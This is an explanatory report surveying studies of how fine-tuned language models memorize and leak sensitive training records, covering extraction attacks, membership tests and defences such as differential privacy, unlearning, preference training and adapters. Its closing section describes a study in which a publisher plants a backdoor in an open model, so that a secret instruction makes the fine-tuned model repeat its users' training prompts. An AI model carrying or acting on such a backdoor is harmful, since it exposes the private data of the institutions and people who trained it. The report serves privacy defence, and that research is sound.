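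A high score may also depend on what the testers chose to count. *Morpheus* (2026), a test of a de-identification program for Greek medical text, discusses an earlier result in which a local Llama model removed 99.2% of the identifying characters from 250 German clinical letters. That figure covered the patient's name, date of birth, identification number and address, but not clinicians' names, dates of care or institutional details. In the Greek test, dates of care and institutional details made up 254 of the 271 items that the program failed to remove. These are similar to the facts that Ronaghi and colleagues' attacker used so effectively, so an office should check that its program looks for them.

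Testers grade a detection program against documents in which people have marked every identifying detail they could find, but people can miss some. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) reports that a language model with instructions written for the particular institution found details that both the programs and the human markers had missed. However, *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), a survey of de-identification with language models, warns that faulty de-identification can change clinical facts, and that researchers lack standard data and measures for testing it. A model trained on the altered text would learn those errors.

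Some records identify a person even without names or dates. Suppose a school file describes a girl whose father runs the local fire station and whose brother died in a canoeing accident. If a program removed every name, people in the town would still recognize her. Ronaghi and colleagues list occupation, geography, family relationships and long-term history among the details that can identify someone this way. They add that detection of identifying information works less well for some demographic groups, which leaves those people more exposed. Neither their experiment nor Yale's included a model trained on de-identified notes, so neither measures how much de-identification would reduce leakage.

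### Text inherited from a medical starting model

A hospital's model can also reproduce text from the records of patients the hospital never treated, if the starting model was trained on those records. Me-LLaMA, for example, is a version of Llama 2 trained further on medical literature and hospital notes, including MIMIC-III, a research database with identifying details removed. When Li and colleagues gave the 13-billion-weight Me-LLaMA the first 50 tokens of MIMIC-III samples, it produced a 30-token match for 15.32% of them. A 7-billion-weight Llama 2 did so for 0.10%. The matches should not reveal names, but they come from real patients' records. A starting model trained on notes whose identifying details were removed less carefully could reveal names as well.

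Further fine-tuning does not reliably remove such text. Li and colleagues tested this on Meditron, another medical model, with clinical guidelines in place of patient notes. They compared the set of passages A that Meditron reproduced before fine-tuning on medical exam questions with the set B that it reproduced afterwards:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap is the number of passages in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It was 72% with a 50-token opening and 87% with a 500-token opening. The 87% figure slightly understates how much survived, because the denominator includes passages that appeared only after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model still reproduced about 93% of the passages that Meditron had reproduced before. This is welcome for guidelines, which a medical model ought to remember. Patient notes may well persist in the same way, but the study did not test that.

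The amount of memorized text also depends heavily on how a model is trained. The developers of PMC-LLaMA, a third medical model, released a version fine-tuned on medical exam questions, and it produced 30-token matches for 18.20% of them. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned PMC-LLaMA on the same questions with their own settings, the rate was 3.00%. They suspect the developers trained their version for too long. A hospital choosing between the two versions could not detect this difference from the model's name or a list of its training data.

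The hospital also could not easily test whether its model had inherited patient text from another hospital, because it does not have that hospital's records to use as openings. In the Yale experiment, Med-Llama-3 was only slightly more accurate than Llama-3-Instruct after training, but it matched twice as many training records when given a 50-token opening. When the gain in accuracy is that small, a general starting model looks like the safer choice.

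## Names in Munich hospital records, and four ways of suppressing them

In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested whether models memorize names that appear in the records they read during fine-tuning but not in the answers they learn to give. The records came from the orthopaedics department of the Technical University of Munich's hospital. Some of the models became better at completing the names, and the team compared four methods of preventing this.

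### Three sets of records

The largest dataset contained 26,306 German discharge summaries from 1996 to 2014. Each summary covers the patient's history, treatment and medication, and has a section on follow-up, such as when to remove the stitches. The model had to write the follow-up section from the rest of the summary. Real follow-up sections sometimes contain people's names, so the team searched for identifying details using fixed rules, a language model and a manual review, and replaced what it found with placeholders.

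The second set contained 2,553 pathology reports on bone and soft-tissue tumours. The model had to extract five facts from each, such as whether the tumour was malignant. The third set was a public collection of synthetic financial documents in seven languages. The model sorted about 30,000 of them into 52 types.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3.2 1B, which has about one billion weights, with a QLoRA adapter. The team chose the settings that worked best for each task, without regard to privacy, as most offices would. In the main run, the model's score for how closely its follow-up plans matched the doctor's in meaning rose from 0.52 to 0.71, where 1 is a close match.

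### Why a name in the input leaves a trace

Like the Yale team, Szep and colleagues list their training settings but don't say whether the program scored the model's predictions of the input as well as the answer. If it did, it trained the model directly to predict the names in the input.

Names in the letter can affect training even if the program scores only the answer. The model processes every token of the letter before it predicts the follow-up plan, and training adjusts the weights that do this processing. Suppose an invented surgeon, Dr Aumüller, always orders an X-ray after six weeks. The name then helps predict the plan, so training can strengthen the model's response to it. This doesn't directly teach the model to write "Aumüller" after "Dr", and it probably leaves a weaker trace than scoring the name would, which is why Furukawa and Oprea put their invented details in the answers.

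The Munich team suspects that whether the model memorizes a name depends more on the name's context and its usefulness for the task than on how often it occurs. Details in the headers of the discharge summaries were among the most frequent but did not help with planning follow-up. The model memorized them only when the team raised the learning rate about tenfold.

The trained model also generally gave the real names in the discharge summaries much higher probabilities than the untrained model did. As in the Yale test, part of that increase may come from learning house style, such as where names usually occur in a letter.

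### What counts as a hit

The team used the true-prefix test, giving the model the 50 tokens before a name and letting it continue for up to 25 tokens. For example, an invented letter might read "After the operation, patient Petra Hofmann walked with crutches". In the plain version, the prompt stops before "Petra", and the test counts a hit if the model continues with "Petra Hofmann" or something very close. An easier version also supplies the first letter, "P".

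A third score, which the paper calls cross-memorization, counts any name the model writes that occurs anywhere in the dataset. If the model writes "Thomas Müller" and some other letter mentions a Thomas Müller, the name counts. A model that produces common German names can score high without having been trained on any of the records.

Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 1B scored 1 hit on the plain test, 25 with the first letter and 1,940 when any name counted. After fine-tuning, the main run scored 1, 91 and 1,604. The 91 hits involved only 15 distinct names, the same number as before. Four more runs with different random seeds, which set the chance elements of training, scored between 29 and 36 on the first-letter test, so the usual increase was much smaller. Each run took up to a day on a data-centre graphics card, and an office that trains only once would not know whether its run was ordinary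 or like the one that scored 91.

The any-name score can be especially misleading. In one experiment, the team told the model that the text came from a confidential training corpus and asked it to continue the text exactly. The trained model's output contained 44,138 hits, while the untrained model's contained 44,304. Szep and colleagues conclude from results like these that the bare true-prefix test underestimates memorization. But the untrained model, which had never seen the letters, scored just as high, so the instruction seems mainly to make a model produce many plausible names.

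Training affected other identifying details differently from names. On the plain test, correct postcodes fell from 775 to 30 after training, while correct dates barely changed, from 1,339 to 1,342. Across all kinds of detail, the trained model completed 0.60%, compared with 0.93% for the untrained one. The trained model apparently followed the style of the hospital's letters in some places where the untrained one had made general guesses.

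### Larger models, smaller datasets and repeated names

With the first letter supplied, hits on the discharge summaries rose in all four models with fewer than four billion weights and fell in all three larger ones. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, fell from 83 hits to 48. The larger models may still have memorized some names. They could already guess more names before training, and the training answers contained placeholders, which taught the models to write placeholders too. In the team's tests on this dataset, placeholders rose from 1,788 to 4,507 after training. A model could therefore gain a few names from memory but lose more lucky guesses, and its total would still fall.

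The pathology reports produced no hits on the plain or first-letter test, before or after training. Szep and colleagues attribute the low leakage to the small dataset and the few names in it. On the synthetic financial documents, the share of names the model completed rose only from 10.0% to 11.3%. The rate varied by language, from 6.9% in Swedish to 10.8% in Spanish. The names in these documents were invented, and may be easier or harder to guess than real ones.

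Names that occurred more often in the discharge summaries appeared only slightly more often in the model's output. The team fitted a straight line to the two counts and found that a hundred more occurrences in the training data went with about five more in the output. R squared was 0.237, so repetition accounted for less than a quarter of the variation. This analysis counted any name in the dataset, so lucky guesses may have obscured a stronger link.

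Furukawa and Oprea found no consistent link with repetition either, but the details in their study all recurred fewer than ten times. Neither result contradicts the evidence from Xiong and colleagues that models memorize repeated text more readily, because a surname in a hundred different sentences is not the same as one passage copied a hundred times. An office still cannot assume that a name is safe because it occurs in only one file.

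### Differential privacy and its arithmetic

Differential privacy is the only one of the four methods with a mathematical guarantee. Take two training sets, D and D′, that are the same except that one contains an extra record. Training involves random choices, so either set could lead to many different models. Let A be the training procedure and S any collection of models that it might produce. The procedure is differentially private, with limits ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), if

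P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every such pair, in either order, and every S. With a small epsilon, adding or removing one record barely changes which models are likely to result. Delta is a small allowance for exceptions, which the Munich team set at 1 in 100,000.

To meet this limit, the training program calculates a separate gradient for each record. A gradient is the list of weight changes that would reduce that record's loss fastest. If its length exceeds a limit C, the program shrinks it to C, a step known as clipping. With C = 1, an unusual letter whose gradient has length 5 gets cut to 1, while a gradient of length 0.8 stays as it is. The program adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise and divides by the number of records B:

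average gradient = (1/B) · [Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise]

Here gᵢ is the gradient of record i and ‖gᵢ‖ is its length. No record can contribute more than C, so noise in proportion to C can hide whether it was used. The noise also hides some of what the office wants the model to learn. A larger batch spreads the noise over more records, so the team used 1,024 discharge summaries per adjustment instead of 128.

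Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that someone's record was in the training data, which is odds of 1 to 99. Ignoring delta, nothing the attacker learns from the model can multiply those odds by more than e^ε. At epsilon 2, that factor is 7.39, so the odds can reach 7.39 to 99, a probability of about 7%. At epsilon 6, the factor is 403, and the probability can reach about 80%. At epsilon 8, the highest value the team considered, the probability can reach 97%.

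These are upper limits, and real attacks may fall far short of them. But attacks on models without this protection can be strong. Ilić and colleagues identified 46.7% of the training texts of a fine-tuned Llama 2 model while wrongly flagging 1% of other texts. At epsilon 2, no attack could identify more than about 7.4% at the same false-alarm rate. At epsilon 6, the limit is above 99%, so the guarantee by itself provides very little protection, though the noise may make attacks harder in practice.

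### A patient with many letters

The guarantee covers one training example, which in Munich was one discharge summary. If a patient has k summaries in the training data, adding or removing all of them can multiply the attacker's odds by as much as e^(kε), again ignoring delta. With three summaries at epsilon 2, the factor is e^6, which raises the ceiling on the attacker's confidence from 7% to 80%. Many people in a hospital archive or a council's housing files would have more than three documents.

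An office could instead treat all of a person's documents as one example and clip their combined gradient. It would need to know which documents belong to whom, and the noise would probably reduce accuracy more. The Munich data did not show which letters belonged to the same person, so the team could not try this.

Even that would leave a gap, because people also appear in other people's files. A mother's address and history of abuse might be in the school records of all three of her children. Differential privacy limits what a model reveals about whoever contributed a record, regardless of whom the text describes. Szep and colleagues take this distinction from *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, by Lukas, Salem and colleagues.

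### Three methods that start from a list of names

Unlearning is meant to remove information from a model after fine-tuning. The team used a method called UnDial, which gives the model the text before a name, lowers the name's probability in the model's predictions for the next token, and trains the model to match the altered probabilities. To lower the probability, UnDial subtracts a fixed amount from the name's score, which divides the name's odds by e raised to that amount. Subtracting 5, for instance, turns a probability of 50% into a target of 0.7%. The other tokens keep their relative probabilities, which should limit damage to the model's other abilities.

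The regularization method applies the same idea during fine-tuning. The program alternates between the ordinary loss, which improves the follow-up plans, and the UnDial loss, which lowers the probabilities of selected names.

Preference training shows the model pairs of answers and trains it to favour one over the other. The team took passages with at least two identifying details close together. In each pair, the preferred continuation had placeholders and the rejected one had the original details. The method, direct preference optimization, reduces this loss:

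L = −ln σ(β · [ln(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − ln(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

Here x is the text before the details, y⁺ is the version with placeholders and y⁻ is the original. π is the probability under the model in training, and π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as y⁺ becomes more probable relative to y⁻ than it was under the frozen copy. A smaller β lets the model differ more from the frozen copy, and the team needed a value of 0.01, a tenth of the usual one. When they set the learning rate too high, the model masked too much and lost other abilities.

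All three methods require someone to find the names first, and an office with a good list could more easily remove those names before fine-tuning. But Lukas and colleagues found that removing identifying details reduces leakage without preventing it, so a method that also suppresses names the list missed would be useful. The Munich team partly tested this by using 6,000 names from the discharge summaries for unlearning and regularization and measuring leakage on other names.

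### How the four methods compared

The table gives results for Llama 3.2 1B on the discharge summaries, with averages where the team ran a method more than once. For differential privacy, the team used an epsilon of 6.

| Method | Runs | Hits with first letter | Distinct names among them | Plain-test hits, any name in dataset | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 25 | 15 | 1,940 | 0.52 |
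| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5 | 45.6 | 14.0 | 1,562 | 0.72 |
| Differential privacy | 3 | 27.3 | 13.0 | 327 | 0.70 |
| Unlearning | 5 | 29.0 | 13.8 | 1,631 | 0.70 |
| Regularization | 1 | 6,841 | 142 | 5,388 | 0.68 |
| Preference training | 5 | 31.0 | 13.0 | 1,343 | 0.72 |

Szep and colleagues conclude that even the best methods cut direct memorization by only about 40%, which corresponds to the drop from 45.6 hits to 27.3 with differential privacy. This is less discouraging than it sounds, because the model already scored 25 before fine-tuning, and a privacy method doesn't need to remove names that a model can guess. The figure is also uncertain, because the reduction varied widely between runs. In the three seeds that the team used both with and without differential privacy, hits fell from 91 to 30 (67%), from 36 to 31 (14%) and from 36 to 21 (42%).

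Regularization made leakage far worse on these records, although it slightly reduced the number of names that the model completed on the synthetic documents. The team blames the increase on the conflict between the method's two training goals. The method was run only once on the discharge summaries, so it is unclear whether it usually fails this badly, but an office has no reason to risk using it.

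The ranking changes if an attacker asks repeatedly. The team let the models choose tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and took 32 continuations of each opening. In the main run, ordinary fine-tuning produced 71 correct names without the first letter, differential privacy 91, unlearning 43, and preference training 42. Adding preference training to a differentially private model gave 107, so combining the two did not help here.

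Differential privacy was also hard to set up, and its results sometimes varied widely between runs. How much it reduced accuracy depended on the dataset. The follow-up plans got only slightly worse, but the F1 score on the pathology reports fell from 0.86 to 0.55, and accuracy on the synthetic documents fell from 87% to 75%. The pathology model was trained on only 2,041 reports, which may be closer to what a small office has than 26,000 letters.

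Larger models changed the comparison again. The next table shows hits with the first letter supplied, from one run of each method.

| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 25 | 40 | 83 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91 | 57 | 48 |
| Differential privacy | 30 | 23 | 50 |
| Unlearning | 31 | 37 | 51 |
| Preference training | 31 | 26 | 3 |

Preference training reduced the 8B model's hits from 48 to 3. Across 32 random continuations of each opening, correct names fell from 226 to 14, and plain-test hits on any name in the dataset fell from 5,469 to 18. The task score dropped from 0.74 to 0.70. These reductions in names are much better than a 40% cut, and if they hold up in repeated runs, preference training would be the most promising of the four methods for models of this size.

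The 8B model ended up with far fewer hits than it had before any training, so it must have stopped writing names it could easily have guessed. It seems to have learned to withhold names in general. That would help against someone who can only ask questions, but the names may still be in the weights. Furukawa and Oprea cite work in which researchers partly reversed such training in a commercial model and recovered training data. Someone who stole an institution's weights could try the same by fine-tuning the model again.

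### What the May 2026 experiment adds

The Munich tests mostly generated text by choosing the model's most likely token at each step, which can miss the right answer. When a model starts to write a birthday, for example, it might give "12/1" a higher probability than "12/3", even though "12/31" is the most likely complete date. Furukawa and Oprea's experiment, published in May 2026, shows how much a more patient attacker can gain.

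Their search method therefore keeps hundreds of partial guesses until it can compare complete ones. For cities and dates of birth, it then corrects for guesses that are likely for anyone:

score(C) = ln P(C | prompt about the person) − ln P(C | general prompt)

C is a possible answer, such as a city, and the general prompt mentions only the type of detail. If a model suggests Chicago for everyone, Chicago scores low, while a small town moves up the list if it becomes likely only after a particular name. On the medical data, an attacker who knew only the name found the right city within fifty guesses 15.7% of the time, compared with 8.6% for the best standard search.

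In the May 2026 experiment, fine-tuning increased the risk more in larger models, the opposite of the pattern in Munich. The attacker knew the person's name and symptoms and had five guesses at an email address. Fine-tuning slightly lowered the success rate in a model with 3 billion weights, but raised it by 4.8 percentage points in one with 7 billion and by 13.8 points in one with 14 billion. The training answers probably explain much of the difference between the two studies, since they contained personal details in this experiment and placeholders in Munich. An office that wants a model to draft letters containing names and addresses is closer to the May 2026 experiment, so it shouldn't be reassured by the falling counts in Munich's larger models.

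Starting from a chat model did not prevent the leak. With a chat version of the 7-billion-weight model, an attacker who knew only a name and had 25 guesses found the right email address 3.1% of the time before fine-tuning and 11.4% after. Furukawa and Oprea found the same problem in a closed model. When they fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash through its online service, the success rate with 50 guesses rose from 5.5% to 13.2%. An office that fine-tunes through a cloud provider therefore still faces the risk that the model will memorize sensitive records.

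They evaluated only one defence, masking identifying details before training, so their results don't change the ranking of the four Munich methods. They measured the drawbacks of masking and what the masking program misses, but didn't test how much an attacker could still recover. The program found every email address, but only 13% of the items it labelled as dates or times were correct. Some of the others were medication quantities, which a medical model needs to learn correctly.

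Models trained on the masked text also wrote placeholders where users needed real details. In tasks such as drafting an email to a doctor, 35.7% of the medical model's answers and 15.2% of the legal model's contained at least one placeholder. Replacing each real name with an invented one might avoid this, but the experiment did not include this method.

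## Whether training a small adapter leaks less: the Toronto experiments and later tests

*A Study on the Extraction of Training Dataset from Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Vavekanand, Ruzimbaevich and Jumaniyozova, 2025) reports needing a cluster of data-centre cards to train every weight of a 7-billion-weight model, but only one card to train an adapter for the same model. Adapters usually leak less training data than full training, but they can still leak a great deal. The experiment most often cited in their favour used an attack that misses much of what a model has memorized.

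### The Toronto experiments

Wang and Li, of the University of Toronto, published that experiment in June 2025. They fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on scientific papers from arXiv. The papers dated from 2023, so they could not have been in GPT-2's original training data. They trained each model once in full and once with a rank-16 adapter, making ten passes over the data each time. In some runs they repeated papers while keeping the dataset the same size. A set of 1,000 documents with 20 copies of each paper has only 50 different papers, and the model trains on each one 200 times over ten passes.

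To look for leaks, the Toronto researchers prompted each trained model with only the start-of-text marker and collected 1,000 samples of its output. They then used a plagiarism detector to compare the samples with the training papers. When the training data contained 20 copies of each paper, the detector classed more than half the samples from the fully trained GPT-2 Small (124 million weights) as paraphrases of training papers. It found almost nothing in samples from models trained with adapters, whatever the model size or number of copies.

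Wang and Li also scored how similar in meaning each sample was to the nearest training text, and treated anything above 0.8 out of 1 as a close match. Full training produced near-identical texts once each paper appeared five times in the training data. Most adapter samples scored around 0.4 to 0.5, even when each paper appeared 20 times. When they trained GPT-2 Small on ChatDoctor, a collection of patients' questions and doctors' replies, no sample from the adapter version scored above 0.8.

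The study's two newer models, Llama 3 models with 1 and 8 billion weights, were trained only with adapters. Fewer than five samples from the larger model exceeded 0.8, but the study had no fully trained Llama for comparison, so it is unclear how much the adapter contributed to this low count.

The GPT-2 comparison may also favour adapters. Wang and Li give a single learning rate for all their GPT-2 training, whereas *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) used a rate ten times higher for adapters than for full training. At the same rate an adapter may simply learn less, and full training did score best on the writing task. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) cites work suggesting that adapters are not a robust defence when both models have to perform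 equally well. By contrast, *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports much less memorization with little or no loss of performance on medical, legal and financial data. It studied federated learning, in which several institutions train a shared model without pooling their records.

### What free sampling misses

A model can memorize how a record continues and still be very unlikely to start writing that record. The probability that it writes the whole record unprompted is

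P(record) = P(opening) × P(rest | opening)

Suppose a model completes a discharge letter correctly nine times in ten when given the first 50 tokens, but produces those 50 tokens unprompted only once in a million samples. A thousand unprompted samples would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing the letter. The true-prefix test would reveal it nine times in ten because it supplies the opening.

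Adapters do leak under this test, since the Yale models had adapters and copied passages from patient records when given their openings. The Toronto result therefore applies to someone who lets a chatbot write freely and hopes a real record appears, and is much weaker evidence about a colleague who has the first lines of a letter. Wang and Li leave open whether stronger attacks would extract more.

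### A shop's customer records

Vavekanand and colleagues imagined a small business that fine-tunes a chatbot on customer records to recommend products, and invented 1,000 customers with names, purchases and card numbers. Each training prompt included a card number, and the answer named a product. The attacker knew everything in the prompt except the card number, so they gave the model the text up to that number and had it continue. This worked because the training program scored the model on predicting the prompts as well as the answers.

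After 15 passes over data on 100 customers, the fully trained model reproduced none of the card numbers. After 16 passes it reproduced 98, a jump so abrupt that the exact threshold probably won't apply elsewhere. A QLoRA adapter still memorized card numbers, but more gradually, reproducing 2 complete numbers after 15 passes and 28 after 20. In another run with 100 customers and 20 passes, apparently with shorter prompts, an adapter reproduced 59.

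The number of times the model saw each customer mattered most. The team trained three adapters for about 2,000 adjustments each:

| Customers | Passes over the data | Card numbers fully memorized |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 63 | 81% |
| 100 | 20 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0% |

Few offices would make 20 passes. In the full-training run, the loss on held-back examples had already started to rise by the sixteenth pass, so an office that kept the version with the lowest loss would have stopped earlier. But even a few passes are not necessarily safe. When Ilić and colleagues fully trained a 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 on news articles, their membership test identified 54.1% of the training texts after one pass and 90.2% after three, while wrongly flagging 1% of other texts.

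Storing the frozen model at lower precision, as QLoRA does, reduced memorization slightly. With 32 customers, the adapter memorized 13 card numbers when the frozen model used 4 bits per weight, 17 at 8 bits and 19 at 16 bits. A larger α, the number that sets how strongly the adapter affects the model's output, increased memorization.

### Detecting which records the model saw

Ilić and colleagues also ran their membership test on three models trained both ways on the same news articles. The table shows the share of training texts that the test identified, again at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

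| Model | Full training | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 99.0% | 17.6% |

For the smallest model, the adapter reduced detection almost to the level of guessing. The advantage shrank from 55-fold to 6-fold as the models grew, which is a reason not to rely on GPT-2 results when choosing a model with 7 billion weights. The data mattered too, as the 46.7% detection rate for Llama 2 also came from a model with an adapter, but on a different set of news articles. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) compared models with adapters to their public starting model and reached an AUROC of 0.775 (0.5 is guessing) under cautious training settings.

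Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, tested which parts of the model leak most when an adapter changes them. Savine fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on about 3,000 short descriptions of drug side effects from published medical reports. The test compared the probability of each text before and after fine-tuning.

A language model's attention layers let it draw on earlier tokens when predicting the next one. Their query and key matrices determine how much each earlier token counts, and their value and output matrices determine what information it contributes. With rank-1 adapters, the AUROC was 0.68 for the query or key matrices, 0.77 for the output matrices and 0.80 for the value matrices. Savine notes that the matrices that leak most also contribute most to accuracy, so an office can't simply leave them out.

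Savine also repeated one sentence 16 times in the training data, then prompted the model with the first half. A rank-1 adapter on the output matrices was enough for the model to reproduce the second half word for word when it almost always chose the most likely next token. With more random sampling, the output soon strayed from the original. The sentence came from the medical literature, so it may already have been in Llama 2's original training data.

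### How much an adapter can hold

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured the capacity of adapters directly. They trained them on random sequences of 64 tokens, each chosen from 2,048 possibilities. Such a sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information, and a model can predict it better than chance only if training has stored something about it. If the trained model gives the sequence a probability p, the stored information is

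m = max(0, 704 + log₂ p)

On a small test model, adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained weight, compared with 3.95 for full training. At 2 bits per weight, a rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-weight model could hold about 10 megabytes, enough for the names and dates of birth of more than 300,000 people. Ordinary fine-tuning would store far less, because it does not train the adapter only to memorize.

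How much an adapter stored depended heavily on its placement. Adapters on the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, stored 1.5 times as much as adapters of the same size on the attention layers, and more than four times as much in a model with half a billion weights. Wang and Li describe adding their adapters to the attention layers, so they may have tested the placement with the least room for memorization. The clinical-note project adapted seven kinds of matrix, which normally include those in the feed-forward layers.

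Tan and colleagues also planted invented eight-digit identifiers in the answers of a more ordinary training task and trained for three passes over the data. After one appearance in the data, a rank-4 adapter had stored an average of 4.5 of an identifier's 26.4 bits, which leaves an attacker a chance of about one in 4 million of guessing it. With 4 copies the adapter stored 18.9 bits, which raises the chance to about one in 180, and with 16 copies it stored 23.8 bits, or about one in 6. Duplicates therefore increase what an adapter memorizes, although the free samples in Toronto did not show this effect. When the team instead used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers it generates, the adapter stored none of the secrets because the model almost never guessed them.

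The evidence on rank is mixed. Savine found that leakage rose with rank and levelled off near 50. In *Prune the Leaky Neurons* (2026), an attacker choosing a masked name from a list of candidates succeeded 6.64% of the time at rank 4 and 29.90% at rank 32. But Vavekanand and colleagues saw no clear difference between ranks 8, 16 and 32, and Szep and colleagues did not extract more details in Munich after raising the rank eightfold. Capacity may explain the card-number result, since a higher rank adds little when the adapter can already hold far more than the data requires. A thousand 16-digit numbers contain at most about 53,000 bits, while the rank-16 adapter had 42 million weights and could probably hold more than a thousand times as many bits.

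A low rank can also make a canary test misleading. According to *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026), low-rank adapters are less likely to memorize highly random text than text resembling what the starting model would write. So an office could fail to recover a random string it planted even though the model memorized ordinary sentences.

### Combining two models so that neither can reveal a record

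Segal and colleagues propose a defence that is applied as the model generates text. The office splits its records into two halves, with each record in only one half, and trains a separate model on each. For each possible next token, the program compares the two models' scores and keeps the lower one. This preserves what both models learned but makes a detail that only one memorized much less likely to appear.

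The program first divides each probability by the model's typical probability, t, which is the geometric mean over all possible tokens. If the two models give token y the probabilities p(y) and q(y), the combined probability is

r(y) = min(p(y)/tₚ, q(y)/t_q) / Z

where Z makes the results add up to 1. Take a simplified example from the paper, in which the next token must be a digit. One model has memorized an identity number and gives "0" a probability of 91% and every other digit 1%. The other has never seen the number and gives each digit 10%. In the first model, "0" has a relative score of 58 and the other digits 0.64. In the second, every digit scores 1. The lower scores are 1 for "0" and 0.64 for the rest, so the combined probability of "0" is only 15%. Taking the lower of the raw probabilities would have left it at 53%.

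Before combining the models, the full method also resets each model's token scores to those of the starting model, except for the ten tokens where fine-tuning made the most important difference. This makes it possible to prove a limit on how much more likely the combined model is to produce a token than a similar model that never saw the record. Parts of that limit depend on the models and have to be measured, but they were small in the team's tests.

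The team trained models in full on invented names paired with ten-digit identity numbers. An attacker who supplied a name recovered the whole number from an ordinary model 73% of the time and from the combined one less than 0.1% of the time. Accuracy on three other datasets did not fall. However, the team had trained the ordinary model on only half of the records, so this comparison does not show how much accuracy an office would lose by splitting its data.

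Adapters alone did not provide this protection. After 20 training passes with a rank-64 adapter, the attacker recovered an average of 9.79 of the ten digits, compared with 0.39 from the combined model.

The method would be hard for a small office to use. The office would have to run the starting model and both fine-tuned models for every token. It would also have to keep everything about a person in the same half of the training data, including mentions in relatives' files, because the guarantee fails if both models have seen the same secret. The proof also assumes that an attacker can query only the combined model, but a thief who copied the model files could query each one separately.

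### Joining short records

Training programs often join short examples end to end to fill a long sequence, which is called packing. Segal and colleagues mention in an appendix that packing "dramatically reduced memorization" with adapters, so much that they could not test their defence properly and switched to one short record per sequence. They give no figures for the packed runs.

Fewer adjustments may be part of the reason. If a program makes one adjustment per sequence, packing 80 records into each sequence cuts the number of adjustments 80-fold. In *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026), cutting a training run from about 2,400 adjustments to 300 reduced memorization, on average, by as much as a more protective set-up had. Each canary presumably also appeared fewer times in the shorter run.

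Packing could also hide memorization. A model that learned an identity number in the middle of other people's records may not produce it when the attacker supplies only one name, even if the number is still in the weights. An office can reasonably use packing, but it should test the finished model as thoroughly as it would without packing.

| Training choice | Effect on leakage | Main studies | Strength of the evidence |
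|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter instead of full training | Lower, with a smaller advantage in larger models | Wang and Li; Ilić and colleagues | Strong on direction; the size of the effect depends on the attack, and few tests compare equally useful models |
| Higher rank | Higher in some tests, unchanged in others | Savine; *Prune the Leaky Neurons*; Vavekanand and colleagues; Szep and colleagues | Mixed |
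| Adapter on feed-forward layers instead of attention layers | Higher capacity to memorize | Tan and colleagues | Moderate; small models and random text |
| More passes over the data (epochs) | Higher | Vavekanand and colleagues; Ilić and colleagues | Strong; the Yale study found the same with real records |
| More duplicates | Higher when the attacker asks for the repeated item; no visible effect on free samples from adapters | Tan and colleagues; Wang and Li | Fairly strong, but mostly from planted secrets |
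| Packing short records into long sequences | Lower with adapters | Segal and colleagues | Weak; one remark without figures |

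## A starting model built to give up its user's training data: the Tsinghua experiment

In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested what could happen if the publisher of a starting model wanted to obtain its users' fine-tuning data. The publishers in the experiments described so far had no such aim. The team, mostly from Tsinghua University in Beijing, trained a backdoor into a model, fine-tuned it on new data as an unsuspecting institution would, and then recovered most of the prompts in that data just by querying the fine-tuned model.

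The attack recovers only the prompts from the training data, but these can be sensitive too. In the clinical-note project, each prompt contained the whole conversation between doctor and patient. Someone who recovers a prompt can also submit it to the model and will probably get an answer close to the one in the training data.

### What the team built

The team used four models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 3 to 32 billion weights. Acting as the publisher, it trained each model on 5,000 public examples of ordinary instructions. It mixed in examples that taught the model to repeat a prompt from its training data when given a secret instruction. The instruction includes an opening word for the prompt, such as "What", so the attacker can try common opening words in turn.

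Acting as the institution, the team then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 new examples, going over them five times. One dataset contained general questions and tasks, and another included questions about finance. At most 0.28% of the new prompts also appeared in the publisher's data, so the model could not succeed by repeating that data.

The team compared each output r with the training prompt x that shared the longest opening with it:

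match ratio = 2|p| / (|x| + |r|)

Here p is the shared opening, and the bars mean length in tokens. If a prompt and an output are both 20 tokens long and share the first 10, the match ratio is 50%. The table gives averages for the general dataset when the attacker knew which opening words to use. It also gives each starting model's score on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam.

| Model | Match ratio, no backdoor | Match ratio, backdoor | MMLU, no backdoor | MMLU, backdoor |
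|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.6% | 25.3% | 52.7% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.4% | 29.8% | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.4% | 43.3% | 60.4% | 61.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 18.7% | 49.2% | 79.6% | 79.9% |

The backdoor did not show in the exam scores. On a test of how well models follow instructions, the backdoored versions did slightly better than the clean ones, so an office comparing candidates might prefer a backdoored version.

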